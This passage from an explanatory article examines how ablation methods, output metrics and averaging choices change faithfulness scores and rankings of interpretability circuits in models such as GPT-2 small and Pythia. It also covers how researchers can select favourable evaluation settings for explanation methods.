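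The other circuit helps Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything in the model with means, it was right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. With resampling it was never right. The replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with resampling. (This doesn't refute the original study, which was trying to find where in the model the recall happens and didn't claim to have found the full circuit.)

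Miller and colleagues argue that these choices partly determine which circuit is correct. The sports example shows that the replacement value can move the bottom of the scale even for a fixed circuit, which affects how we should read the percentages.

### Above 100% and below 0%

The percentage in these IOI tests is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's:

$$\text{Recovered} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

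A score over 100% means that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right name is larger than the full model's. This can happen when the circuit omits components that reduce that difference. Suppose the name movers add 5 to the logit difference and the negative name movers subtract 1.4, so the full model scores 3.6. A circuit without the negative heads would score 5, or 139%. It would be less faithful than a circuit that scored 87%, because 139% is further from 100%. Wang and colleagues avoid this confusion by using the absolute gap between the two logit differences in their formal definition, so that too much and too little count equally.

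A circuit that scores 0% has no preference between the names, and one that scores below 0% usually prefers the wrong one. The exceptions are prompts that the full model gets wrong, which were 0.7% of the IOI prompts. The denominator is negative for these prompts, so a circuit that answers correctly gets a negative score.

Reading 0% as "the circuit does nothing" also assumes that a fully ablated model has no preference. If it does have one, some of the circuit's score comes from whatever the ablation left behind. Arora and colleagues therefore subtract the fully ablated model's score from both parts of the fraction:

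$$\text{Normalised score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \text{LD}_{\text{ablated}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{model}} - \text{LD}_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Normalisation can change a circuit's faithfulness score even when the circuit's output stays the same. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3. Without normalisation, the score is 3/4, or 75%. Normalisation subtracts the fully ablated model's logit difference from both numbers. If that difference is 1, the score is 2/3, or 67%. If it is −1, the score is 4/5, or 80%.

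Normalisation matters most when the replacement activations favour the wrong answer. If they come from a sentence with the two names' roles swapped, the fully ablated model might score −4, and the same circuit would get 7/8, or 87.5%. With ABC means, the ablated model should have little preference between the names, so normalisation would probably change the 87% less. To compare a normalised score with an unnormalised one, a reader also needs the ablated model's score.

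### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

All of these percentages depend on the logit difference, but researchers also score a model's output in other ways. Zhang and Nanda compared three scores using activation patching. They ran a model on a corrupted prompt, replaced one component's activation with its value from the normal prompt, and measured how far the output moved back towards the normal one. They were looking for important components rather than scoring finished circuits, but the three scores work the same way for both.

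Using probability as the metric can hide components that work against the right answer. In one IOI experiment, changing the second "John" in the prompt to "Mary" made "John" the right answer and left "Mary", the original answer, with an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring a negative name mover should lower that probability further, but it can't fall below zero, so the average effect can't be stronger than −0.03. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which set the threshold at −0.027. One of the two negative heads reached only −0.022 and went undetected.

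Replacing all the names with unrelated ones lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Both negative heads were then detectable by logit difference but not by probability. Logits have no lower bound, so they can still fall when the probability is already close to zero.

The logit difference also cancels out anything that affects both names' logits equally. A head that raises the logits of all names helps the model produce a name, but not choose between "Mary" and "John". Zhang and Nanda argue that such a head doesn't belong in the IOI circuit, which is partly why they recommend the logit difference.

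But the logit difference ignores the rest of the output. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of IOI sentences, yet the right name's probability averages only 49%, with the rest going to other words. A circuit could preserve the logit difference between the two names, give all the other words the wrong probabilities, and still score 100%.

KL divergence takes every possible next word into account. If $P$ is the full model's probability distribution and $Q$ is the circuit's, it is

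$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable choice for finding circuits. But it can become infinite when the computer rounds very small probabilities down to zero, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found with the language model Pythia-160M in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*.

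The choice of model score can even change which part of a prompt seems to matter. In an experiment on factual recall with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda restored MLP activations at different words of the subject. They divided the total effect at the last token of the subject by the total effect at the middle tokens:

| Way of corrupting the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
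|---|---|---|
| Swap the subject for a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Add random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token matters more than the middle ones according to probability and less according to logit difference.

The table also shows that the type of corruption affects the score. Zhang and Nanda prefer swaps because noise seems to break the mechanism under study, an instance of the off-distribution problem inside the network. On normal IOI prompts, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they put 0.26 and 0.21 on the two names. A swap produces another ordinary sentence, so the heads work as usual and attend to the other name.

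### One average, many prompts

Even when Miller and colleagues kept the ablation and the model score fixed, the IOI circuit's faithfulness scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of per cent. With this much variation, it matters whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all the prompts and then divided. Miller and colleagues also computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, which gave substantially higher scores.

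Two prompts are enough to show why:

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second prompt | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |

The ratio of the means is 3.5/4.1, or 85%, but the mean of the ratios is 287.5%. The second prompt dominates the mean of the ratios, although the circuit is off by only 0.4 there, compared with 1.0 on the first prompt. That prompt's ratio is extreme because the model itself had almost no preference on it.

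Wu and colleagues think this accounts for most of the extreme scores. They studied "unfaithfulness", the distance of a normalised score from 100%, so a score of 500% has an unfaithfulness of 4. The spread across prompts remained when they built a separate circuit of roughly the same size for each prompt, so it did not arise only because a circuit built from many prompts fits some of them better than others. In one set of subject-verb sentences, most prompts had a low unfaithfulness but one reached about 20.

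They then compared each score with the strength of the model's behaviour on the prompt, which is the denominator of the fraction. Prompts with a small denominator tended to have a high unfaithfulness. The raw gap between circuit and model showed the opposite pattern and tended to be smaller on those prompts. So the circuits with the worst percentages were often quite close to the model in absolute terms. Wu and colleagues found broadly the same trends for IOI and for choosing a later year, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. (For the raw gap they left out the prompts with the strongest behaviour, because on the later-year task the gap first grew with the model's behaviour and then shrank.)

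Division alone doesn't explain the effect, because the circuit's error could have shrunk in proportion to the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues propose a mechanism called selective contribution scaling. When the model's behaviour is weak, the most important edges contribute much less, while the contributions of the many minor edges hardly change. A circuit of fixed size consists mainly of important edges, so it captures a smaller share of the total on these prompts. The circuit does leave out relatively more of what the model is doing, but there is little behaviour to explain.

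A circuit's score on a single prompt can also get worse as the circuit grows. For the prompt with the worst result, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, while some larger circuits reached about 80. A small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence and lose the match when it gains more edges, even if it becomes a better description of the model overall.

Wu and colleagues therefore recommend the ratio of the means, which Wang and colleagues used. It gives less weight to prompts on which the model barely has a preference, and it fits the way most algorithms find circuits, by averaging each edge's importance over all the prompts. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel under either method. If the model scores 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 7 and 1, the ratio of the means and the mean of the ratios are both 100%. Neither would reveal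 the problem that Miller and colleagues warn about, that a circuit can do well on average by balancing very high scores against very low ones.

Small denominators are a convincing explanation for scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, since it is hard to see how else a ratio could get so large. They are a less convincing explanation for the middle half of the IOI prompts, most of which probably don't have a tiny denominator, since the model's logit difference averages 3.56. Wu and colleagues also tested circuits found by their own algorithm, not the one Wang and colleagues assembled by hand.

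uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, provide evidence that avoids the denominator altogether. They looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's, using KL divergence and resample ablation. The IOI and docstring circuits failed to behave like the full model even on some ordinary inputs from their own tasks. KL divergence doesn't divide by the strength of the model's preference, so a weak preference can't inflate it in the same way. It does count every word in the vocabulary, though, so some of these failures may involve words other than the two names.

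## Does the choice of ablation or metric change which circuit looks best?

Changing the method can change how circuits rank against each other, and in one tiny model it changes which circuit is correct. If it only raised every circuit's score by the same amount, it wouldn't affect the choice between circuits.

### A model with a known algorithm

Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One of their programs reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

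The compiled model has two layers, but the program needs only the MLP in the first and the attention head in the second. One edge runs directly from the input to that head, and the head uses it only for the position of each character.

This edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Zeros remove the positional information, which the model needs. Resampling instead uses an activation from another string, such as z, w, w, y, x, which carries the same positional information, so the head receives what it did before and the output doesn't change.

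This difference explains an apparent failure in earlier work. Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had tested three discovery algorithms on this model and another compiled one:

- ACDC removes edges one at a time and leaves an edge out if its removal barely changes the output.
- Subnetwork probing learns which components it can ablate without changing the output much.
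- Head importance scoring estimates each component's effect from gradients.

All three algorithms use resample ablation or an approximation to it, but Conmy and colleagues graded them against the edges that are necessary under zero ablation. An algorithm therefore lost marks for leaving out the positional edge, even though that edge is unnecessary under resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues graded the algorithms against the edges necessary under resample ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

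Miller and colleagues also adapted subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to rank edges directly. Both algorithms had originally ranked components, and Conmy and colleagues had then included every edge between two important components, which can't give the right answer if two important components share an unimportant edge. ACDC already worked on edges and didn't need this change, so its results are the clearest evidence that the mismatch between ablations caused the failure.

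The same mismatch can affect work on ordinary language models, where researchers often grade an algorithm by how much the circuit it finds overlaps with one that people found by hand. Miller and colleagues warn that this overlap can be misleading if the two circuits were found using different ablations.

### Three ablations, three winners

IOI and the docstring task have no reference program to check circuits against, so researchers compare circuits by their faithfulness scores. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored circuits for both tasks under mean, resample and optimal ablation. For each task, one circuit was built by hand and the others came from three algorithms: ACDC; EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients; and Edge Pruning, which learns whether to keep each edge. They set all three algorithms to match the full model's output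 distribution, measured by KL divergence, with no extra reward for correct answers.

Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*. The method searches for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. Any ablation can lower a circuit's score by removing information about the current input, as intended, but also by feeding later components a value that disrupts them. Suppose a component outside the circuit always outputs either 0 or 10, and a later component behaves erratically when it receives anything in between. Mean ablation might insert 5, whereas optimal ablation could insert 0 or 10.

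Zhang and colleagues learned the constants for all the components outside a circuit together. With $a$ as the set of constants, they minimised the average KL divergence between the full model and the ablated one:

$$a^{*} = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_{\text{model}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{circuit},\,a}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

The constants in optimal ablation don't depend on the input, so they can't carry information about a particular prompt. The tester has to train a new set for each circuit, which took about 10,000 training steps per circuit on IOI. Optimal ablation isn't guaranteed to give a better result than mean ablation here, because each component had the same constant at every word position, whereas the means on IOI could differ by position and sentence template.

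The faithfulness score, $F$, is the normalised score from the previous section, with 0 for the fully ablated model and 1 for the full model. It measures the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong candidates. IOI has one wrong candidate, the other name, and the docstring task has 13.

These are the scores on the docstring task. Zhang and colleagues don't rank the circuits, so the ranks are arithmetic on their published scores, with first place for the score closest to 1:

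| Docstring circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 8 heads | 1.017 (2nd) | 0.765 (4th) | 0.998 (1st) |
| ACDC, smaller | 52 edges | 0.990 (1st) | 0.866 (2nd) | 0.898 (4th) |
| ACDC, larger | 129 edges | 0.729 (3rd) | 0.918 (1st) | 1.006 (2nd) |
| EAP-IG | 500 edges | 0.651 (4th) | 0.842 (3rd) | 1.043 (3rd) |

A different circuit scores best under each ablation. Some margins are tiny, such as 0.998 against 1.006 under optimal ablation, and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for $F$. But the two ACDC circuits differ only in the threshold for removing an edge, and the gaps between them are large. The smaller one scores better under mean ablation (0.990 against 0.729), but the larger one does under optimal ablation (1.006 against 0.898).

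On IOI, the ranks also move:

| IOI circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 26 heads | 0.956 (2nd) | 0.644 (4th) | 0.906 (3rd) |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 (3rd) | 0.887 (3rd) | 0.869 (4th) |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 (1st) | 0.905 (2nd) | 0.985 (1st) |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 (4th) | 1.002 (1st) | 0.971 (2nd) |

Edge Pruning ranks last under mean ablation, where its circuit's logit difference is far above the full model's, but first under resampling. EAP-IG does well throughout, but its circuit has about 25 times as many edges as Edge Pruning's, so comparing their scores doesn't show which algorithm is better at finding a compact circuit.

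The ablation had also influenced the selection of the circuits. For EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, Zhang and colleagues took the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 under resampling on separate prompts, and this may have helped both algorithms in the resample column. The IOI circuit that people built by hand does best under mean ablation, which its authors used. But the advantage of a familiar test isn't universal. The researchers who found the docstring circuit tested it with resampling, and that is where it comes last in the table. (They measured how often it gave the right answer, which is a different score from $F$.)

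### Reproducing the model's mistakes

All these scores are averages, and GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher on only 884 of the 100,000 IOI test prompts. A circuit that always ranked the right name higher would agree with the model on more than 99% of prompts without reproducing any of the model's errors.

The hand-built circuit comes close to this. Under mean ablation, it has an $F$ of 0.956 and agrees with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right. But it makes the same mistake as the model on only 15.2% of the prompts the model gets wrong.

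There is an innocent explanation to rule out. The model may have only a slight preference on the prompts it gets wrong, and then a small error in the circuit would be enough to reverse its choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a prompt that the model got right by about the same margin. The table shows how often each circuit chose the wrong name on these matched prompts. (There are only two names, so the figures for prompts that the model got right are 100% minus the agreement that Zhang and colleagues report.)

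| Circuit | Mean, model right | Mean, model wrong | Resample, model right | Resample, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5.1% | 14.8% | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| ACDC | 8.9% | 11.3% | 19.1% | 24.1% |
| EAP-IG | 18.1% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 51.8% |
| Edge Pruning | 7.0% | 11.1% | 15.7% | 17.3% |

A circuit that captured the reasons for the model's errors would choose the wrong name much more often when the model did than when the model was right. Under resampling, the Edge Pruning circuit chooses the wrong name only slightly more often when the model is wrong (17.3%) than when it is right (15.7%), although its $F$ of 1.002 is almost perfect. Resampling makes the hand-built circuit choose the wrong name much more often when the model is wrong, but also more often when the model is right. The gap between these two rates is about 10 points under mean ablation and 11 under resampling, so resampling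 hardly improves the circuit's ability to distinguish prompts the model gets wrong from those it gets right.

EAP-IG has the largest difference under both ablations. It also reproduces the largest share of errors on the docstring task under all three ablations, even though it never ranks higher than third by $F$ there. The most likely reason is that its circuit is larger than the other algorithms' on both tasks.

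Zhang and colleagues then searched for parts of the model that were missing from the hand-built IOI circuit. They added 63 heads, each at a particular word position, chosen to help the circuit reproduce the model's errors without losing much agreement elsewhere. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of the model's 225 errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on the other prompts fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure raised the share of errors reproduced to between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. Enlarging the circuit therefore helps by itself, but it doesn't account for most of the gain.

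Zhang and colleagues traced some of the recovered errors to restored heads that read the sentence's object. In "gave a bone to", the object shouldn't affect which person receives it, but these heads' output alters the signal that normally turns attention away from the repeated name. When the researchers replaced what those heads read with what they would have read from "gave a snack to", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts where it had newly reproduced an error.

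A defender of the original circuit could reply that it was meant to explain how GPT-2 small finds the right name, not how a bone interferes with that. This is a reasonable description of the circuit, but it is narrower than the claim that the circuit accounts for the model's behaviour on these sentences. Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing errors necessary, but not sufficient, for explaining behaviour.

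Changing what the discovery algorithm optimises also changes which circuit it finds. In a separate test, ACDC's circuits reproduced 9.3% of the model's errors on IOI. When Zhang and colleagues gave the error prompts half the total weight in the search, the circuits reproduced 37.0% of the errors, but their agreement with the model on prompts it got right fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Better than the model, or closer to it?

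A circuit that leaves out interference can outperform the model it is supposed to explain. Mueller and colleagues (2025) have separate scores for performance and closeness in *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, which compares discovery algorithms on several tasks and models. Both scores use circuits of many sizes. If $F(s)$ is the normalised score of a circuit that keeps a share $s$ of the edges, they are

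$$\text{CPR} = \int F(s)\,ds \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int \left|1 - F(s)\right|ds,$$

with both areas estimated from ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards performance, so higher is better and a circuit gains by overshooting the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards closeness, so lower is better and overshooting counts against the circuit.

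CPR and CMD can rank algorithms differently only if some circuits overshoot, because when $F$ stays at or below 1, the two scores always add up to 0.999, the width of the range of sizes. Zhang and colleagues computed both scores for EAP-IG on six combinations of model and task. For Llama-3.1 8B on a set of difficult science questions, the scores are 0.8388 and 0.1602, which add up to 0.999. For Gemma-2 2B on the same questions, they are 1.0017 and 0.0547, which add up to 1.0564, so some of Gemma's circuits must have overshot. Gemma's result on these questions is the best of the six by CPR but the third best by CMD.

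That comparison gives both scores only for EAP-IG, so it ranks models and tasks rather than algorithms. The IOI circuits show that a ranking of algorithms can change with the score, at least when each algorithm is represented by a circuit of a single size. Under mean ablation, a score that rewards performance would put Edge Pruning first with 1.486, followed by ACDC, EAP-IG and the hand-built circuit. A score that rewards closeness puts EAP-IG first and Edge Pruning last.

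Averaging over sizes also requires choosing how to weight them. Both scores weight each size by the width of the interval around it, so half of the area comes from circuits that keep between 50% and 100% of the edges, and only about a tenth from circuits that keep less than 10%. An algorithm can therefore do well on the benchmark without being good at finding small circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note that a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on the benchmark. In their experiments on a copying task, they compared EAP-IG with ACDC at equal sizes, between about 3% and 12% of the edges in the four larger models. ACDC's circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time, and EAP-IG's only 2% to 15%.

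They suggest this happens because EAP-IG ranks each edge separately and can select edges that don't connect. The tasks and models also differ from the benchmark's, so the weighting of large circuits is at most part of the explanation.

### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

The copying task gives a language model a sequence of random words in which a five-word passage appears twice. After the second appearance, the model has to produce the word that followed the passage the first time. Bayat Makou and colleagues divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare words to common ones, and built sequences from each band and from a mixture. They ran ACDC three times on each of the five sets with each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits.

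They then tested circuits at edge level, by ablating every edge outside the circuit, and at source level, by ablating only whole components. A source-level test therefore keeps edges that ACDC rejected if they start from a component with an edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies use something like the source-level test.

The difference was greatest for the "universal core", the edges that ACDC selected for all five sets of sequences. In the largest model, the core was right only 12% of the time in the edge-level test but about 97% of the time in the source-level test. The gap between the tests was 22 percentage points in the smallest model. The full circuits of the largest model averaged 88% in the edge-level test, so someone using that test would reject the core as incomplete. Someone using the source-level test would probably prefer the core, because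 it is smaller and still seems almost complete.

By contrast, ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score in Miller and colleagues' tests of the IOI circuit. They measured a logit difference, which a stricter test can raise or lower, while Bayat Makou and colleagues measured accuracy, which a stricter test usually lowers.

Edges that ACDC selected for at least three of the five sets recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters, though the universal core alone isn't enough. The remaining edges mostly change from one run to the next. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band of words, yet those circuits were almost equally accurate on each other's test sequences. So there may not be a single best circuit, and ACDC seems to pick one of many that work.

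This also means that two circuits can look different without computing anything different. ACDC found somewhat different edges for rare and common words, which might suggest that the model copies them by different methods. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges that were unique to one band to the universal core. If those edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly on their own band. Under resampling, the average improvement on the other sets was 81% to 97% of the improvement on the edges' own band. (The method can detect real specialisation. In small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to use two different rules, it found differences in both the edges and their effects.)

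A small advantage on the edges' own band remained and was statistically significant in every model. The paper attributes this advantage to resampling because it was no longer significant under mean ablation and almost vanished under zero ablation. The evidence for this is weak. Zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for a difference to appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger than under resampling (5 to 7 percentage points compared with 2 to 3), but the results varied more, so it was not significant.

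### The case for mean ablation

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an unusually explicit defence of one ablation, which replaces each activation outside a circuit with its average over the pretraining data. They trained small language models on Python code with nearly all the weights set to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a target level of performance under this ablation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

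The main alternative Gao and colleagues consider is causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It has two requirements. If an explanation treats two values of an activation as equivalent, swapping them should not affect performance. If it treats a component as irrelevant, replacing that component's activation with any value that occurs in the pretraining data should not affect performance. Mean ablation is a weaker form of the second requirement, since it tries only one value. Gao and colleagues found even the full second requirement much harder to satisfy than this weaker form.

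They reply to three objections that the inventors of causal scrubbing made to mean ablation:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The average may be a value that never occurs, which takes the model off-distribution. | This matters only if the circuit depends on components that were supposed to be irrelevant. Even then, a strange value should hurt performance much more often than it helps. |
| The effect on measured performance is unpredictable. | The extra noise probably makes circuits look worse on average. It is unlikely to make them look better than they are. |
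| It removes variation that the model may rely on. | Ablating the circuit itself severely damages performance, which makes a serious problem of this kind less likely but doesn't rule it out. |

The first two replies depend on mean ablation rarely helping a circuit. On IOI, it did seem to help: the same Edge Pruning circuits scored 1.486 with means and 1.002 with resampling, and ACDC's score also rose above 1 with means. Gao and colleagues would not necessarily notice such an effect, because they judge a circuit by its loss on the task, which falls as the circuit becomes more confident in right answers. Like CPR, this measure doesn't penalise a circuit for doing better than the model. They also rescale and shift each circuit's final logits to improve its loss, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. None of this shows that their circuits' scores were inflated, because their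 models are very different from GPT-2 small and they average over all kinds of code instead of over sentences built from the same templates.

Their strongest argument is that resampling can miss components the model needs. In one task, the model is given code that defines a variable as either a set or a string, and later has to choose between ".add" and "+=" after the variable's name. The prompts in each pair use the same name and differ only in the variable's type, so replacing an activation with the one from the other prompt leaves any information about the name intact. The test therefore can't detect the part of the model that copies the name to where it is needed, even though the model can't do the task without that part. The same problem occurs with the positional edge in the compiled model. Replacing the activation with an average over the pretraining data removes the name, so the circuit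 has to include the components that carry it.

In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with this kind of resampling, but they considered the resulting circuits unsatisfying. Anyone comparing the two ablations by score alone would have preferred these circuits, even though they left out part of the mechanism.

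## How easily can a favourable result be selected?

When several defensible tests rank the same methods differently, a researcher can end up reporting the test that favours their own method, even without dishonesty. Psychologists explained how this happens more than a decade ago, and most of their reasoning applies to explanation metrics.

### Choices that nobody has to hide

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions that a study leaves open, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. To show that these decisions can make an impossible effect statistically significant, they ran an experiment in which twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the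 students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, according to their dates of birth (p = 0.040).

They then simulated studies of effects that don't exist. A test at the usual threshold should find such an effect 5% of the time. If the researcher can test either of two related measures or their average, the rate rises to 9.5%. If the researcher can instead drop one of three experimental groups, it rises to 12.6%. If the researcher can do both, and can also add participants after a disappointing first result and control for gender, the rate is 61%.

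Simmons and colleagues attribute this to self-persuasion rather than malice. The right decision is often unclear, and researchers who want a result are good at persuading themselves that the convenient option is correct.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. If the details of that analysis depend on the data, different data would have led to a different analysis, so the researcher has in effect chosen among many analyses without running them. Gelman (2014), in *questions about too good to be true*, makes this point about a study whose analysis fitted its general hypothesis, though the hypothesis left open which cases to exclude, which comparisons to make and which colours to study.

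The same thing could easily happen with heatmaps. Suppose a researcher tests a new method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on black backgrounds, by replacing pixels with black. The method does badly. She remembers that black is a poor replacement on a black background, switches to a blur, and the method ranks first. Her reason for switching is good, and she reports the only test she believes in. But if the first test had gone well, she might never have thought about the background.

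### Eight settings and five methods

A simple calculation shows how much room this leaves. Take five explanation methods that are equally good, and eight settings of a metric that produce independent rankings. Each setting puts a given method first with probability 0.2, so the probability that the method comes first in at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83.$$

If five teams had each invented one of the methods, about four of the teams, on average, could truthfully publish a first place.

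Real settings are correlated, which lowers the figure. Two shades of grey, for example, will usually give similar rankings. If the eight settings fell into three groups that always agreed internally, the probability would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If all eight agreed, it would be 20%. Selection can still have a large effect when the options are correlated. In Simmons and colleagues' first simulation, the two measures had a correlation of 0.5, and choosing between them and their average nearly doubled the rate of false positives.

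Eight variants is a modest number, since combining four baselines with two orders of removal already gives that many. Miller and colleagues found seven different methods in seven studies of circuits.

### Searching for a favourable setting

Wickstrøm and colleagues searched for favourable settings on purpose, to see how far they could push an evaluation. A metric of the deletion type leaves at least four choices open:

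- how many pixels to remove at each step
- what to replace them with
- whether to normalise the attribution scores first
- whether to summarise the model's outputs as an area or as a correlation with the scores

A metric that checks whether a heatmap falls inside a known region of the image usually involves at most one such choice, so there is much less room to select a favourable result.

They write the search as two optimisation problems. Let $F(e_m, a)$ be the score of method $m$'s explanation under settings $a$, with higher scores better, and let $A$ be the settings that other researchers would accept. The first problem is to raise one method's score:

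$$\max_{a \in A}\; F(e_m, a)$$

The second is to raise it relative to its rivals:

$$\max_{a \in A}\; \left[F(e_m, a) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F(e_{m'}, a)\right]$$

The manipulation is hard to spot because it uses only settings in $A$, all of which look normal. In the experiments, $A$ contained 18 combinations of values that are common in published work: three step sizes, three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and a blur), and normalisation on or off. The score was always the area under the deletion curve, so lower was better. The 18 settings probably give only nine different tests, because the area depends only on the order of the pixels, and the normalisation that Wickstrøm and colleagues describe, which uses the mean and standard deviation, doesn't change that order.

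They compared LRP, saliency maps and Kernel SHAP on four datasets. These were MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), with 1,000 images each, PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), with 500, and ImageNet, with 100. On MNIST, changing only the replacement had this effect:

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 (3rd) | 19.31 (1st) |
| Saliency | 20.23 (1st) | 22.96 (2nd) |
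| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 (2nd) | 24.87 (3rd) |

LRP ranks worst with one replacement and best with the other. Both replacements are common, so a reader who saw only one column would have no reason to suspect selective reporting.

For the first problem, they started from a typical setting and optimised for one method at a time. Every method improved on every dataset, with scores falling by 66% to 82%. Part of this gain is probably trivial. The starting scores on ImageNet are around 130, far too high for an average probability, so the area under the curve seems to grow with the number of steps. Removing twice as many pixels at a time would then roughly halve the score of any explanation, good or bad. Such a gain would mislead readers mainly if the rival methods' scores came from a different setting, for instance because they were copied from an earlier paper.

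The second problem is the more important one, because it keeps the settings the same for all three methods. It had the most success on PneumoniaMNIST, where any of the three could win:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (typical setting) | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

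The search was less successful elsewhere. Three methods and four datasets give 12 cases. The favoured method finished first in seven, but in four of those it was already first under the typical setting. So of the eight attempts to move a method up to first place, three worked: LRP on MNIST, and saliency and Kernel SHAP on PneumoniaMNIST. The last two won by only 0.4, and the published tables don't give error bars for these scores. On ImageNet, saliency stayed first whichever method the settings favoured, although its lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3.79 to 0.45.

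Three out of eight is well below what the simple calculation predicts. If three methods were equally good and the nine settings were independent, each method would have a 97% chance of at least one first place. Either the settings are strongly correlated or the methods differ on this metric, and probably both are true. The search was also for a wide margin rather than just first place, so it may have passed over settings in which the favoured method won narrowly.

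These results come from a single kind of metric with a fixed summary. A researcher who can also switch from deletion to insertion, or from an area to a correlation, has more to choose from. (Wickstrøm and colleagues' own remedy is to rank the methods across all the acceptable settings.)

### Building an explainer to fit the metric

Researchers can also design an explainer to score well on a chosen metric. Zhou and Shah (2022) say in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that an explanation "solves" a metric if no other explanation of the same input scores higher. Some familiar methods do this by construction. For example, occlusion always gets 1.0 on the metric that correlates importance scores with the effect of removing each feature on its own, because its importance scores are those effects.

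For most other metrics, a search can find an explanation that scores close to the maximum. Zhou and Shah targeted comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, both averaged over every possible number of words. Their search builds rankings the same way as Edin and colleagues' search for the limits of AOPC, and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On a sentiment classifier for short film-review sentences, the resulting explanations scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of the five established methods. A search that kept only one partial ranking still reached 0.697, in less than a tenth of the time LIME needed.

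An explainer can compute its own faithfulness score in advance, because the metric uses only the input, the model and the explanation, all of which the explainer has. A classifier can't score itself this way, because it has no access to the correct label until after it has made its prediction. Zhou and Shah therefore ask why anyone who accepts the metric as a measure of quality would use an explainer that doesn't optimise it.

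For any explainer, however poor, someone can define a metric that ranks it first, such as closeness to that explainer's own output. Nobody would accept this metric, but it shows that coming first on a metric is no achievement unless there is an independent reason to care about that metric.

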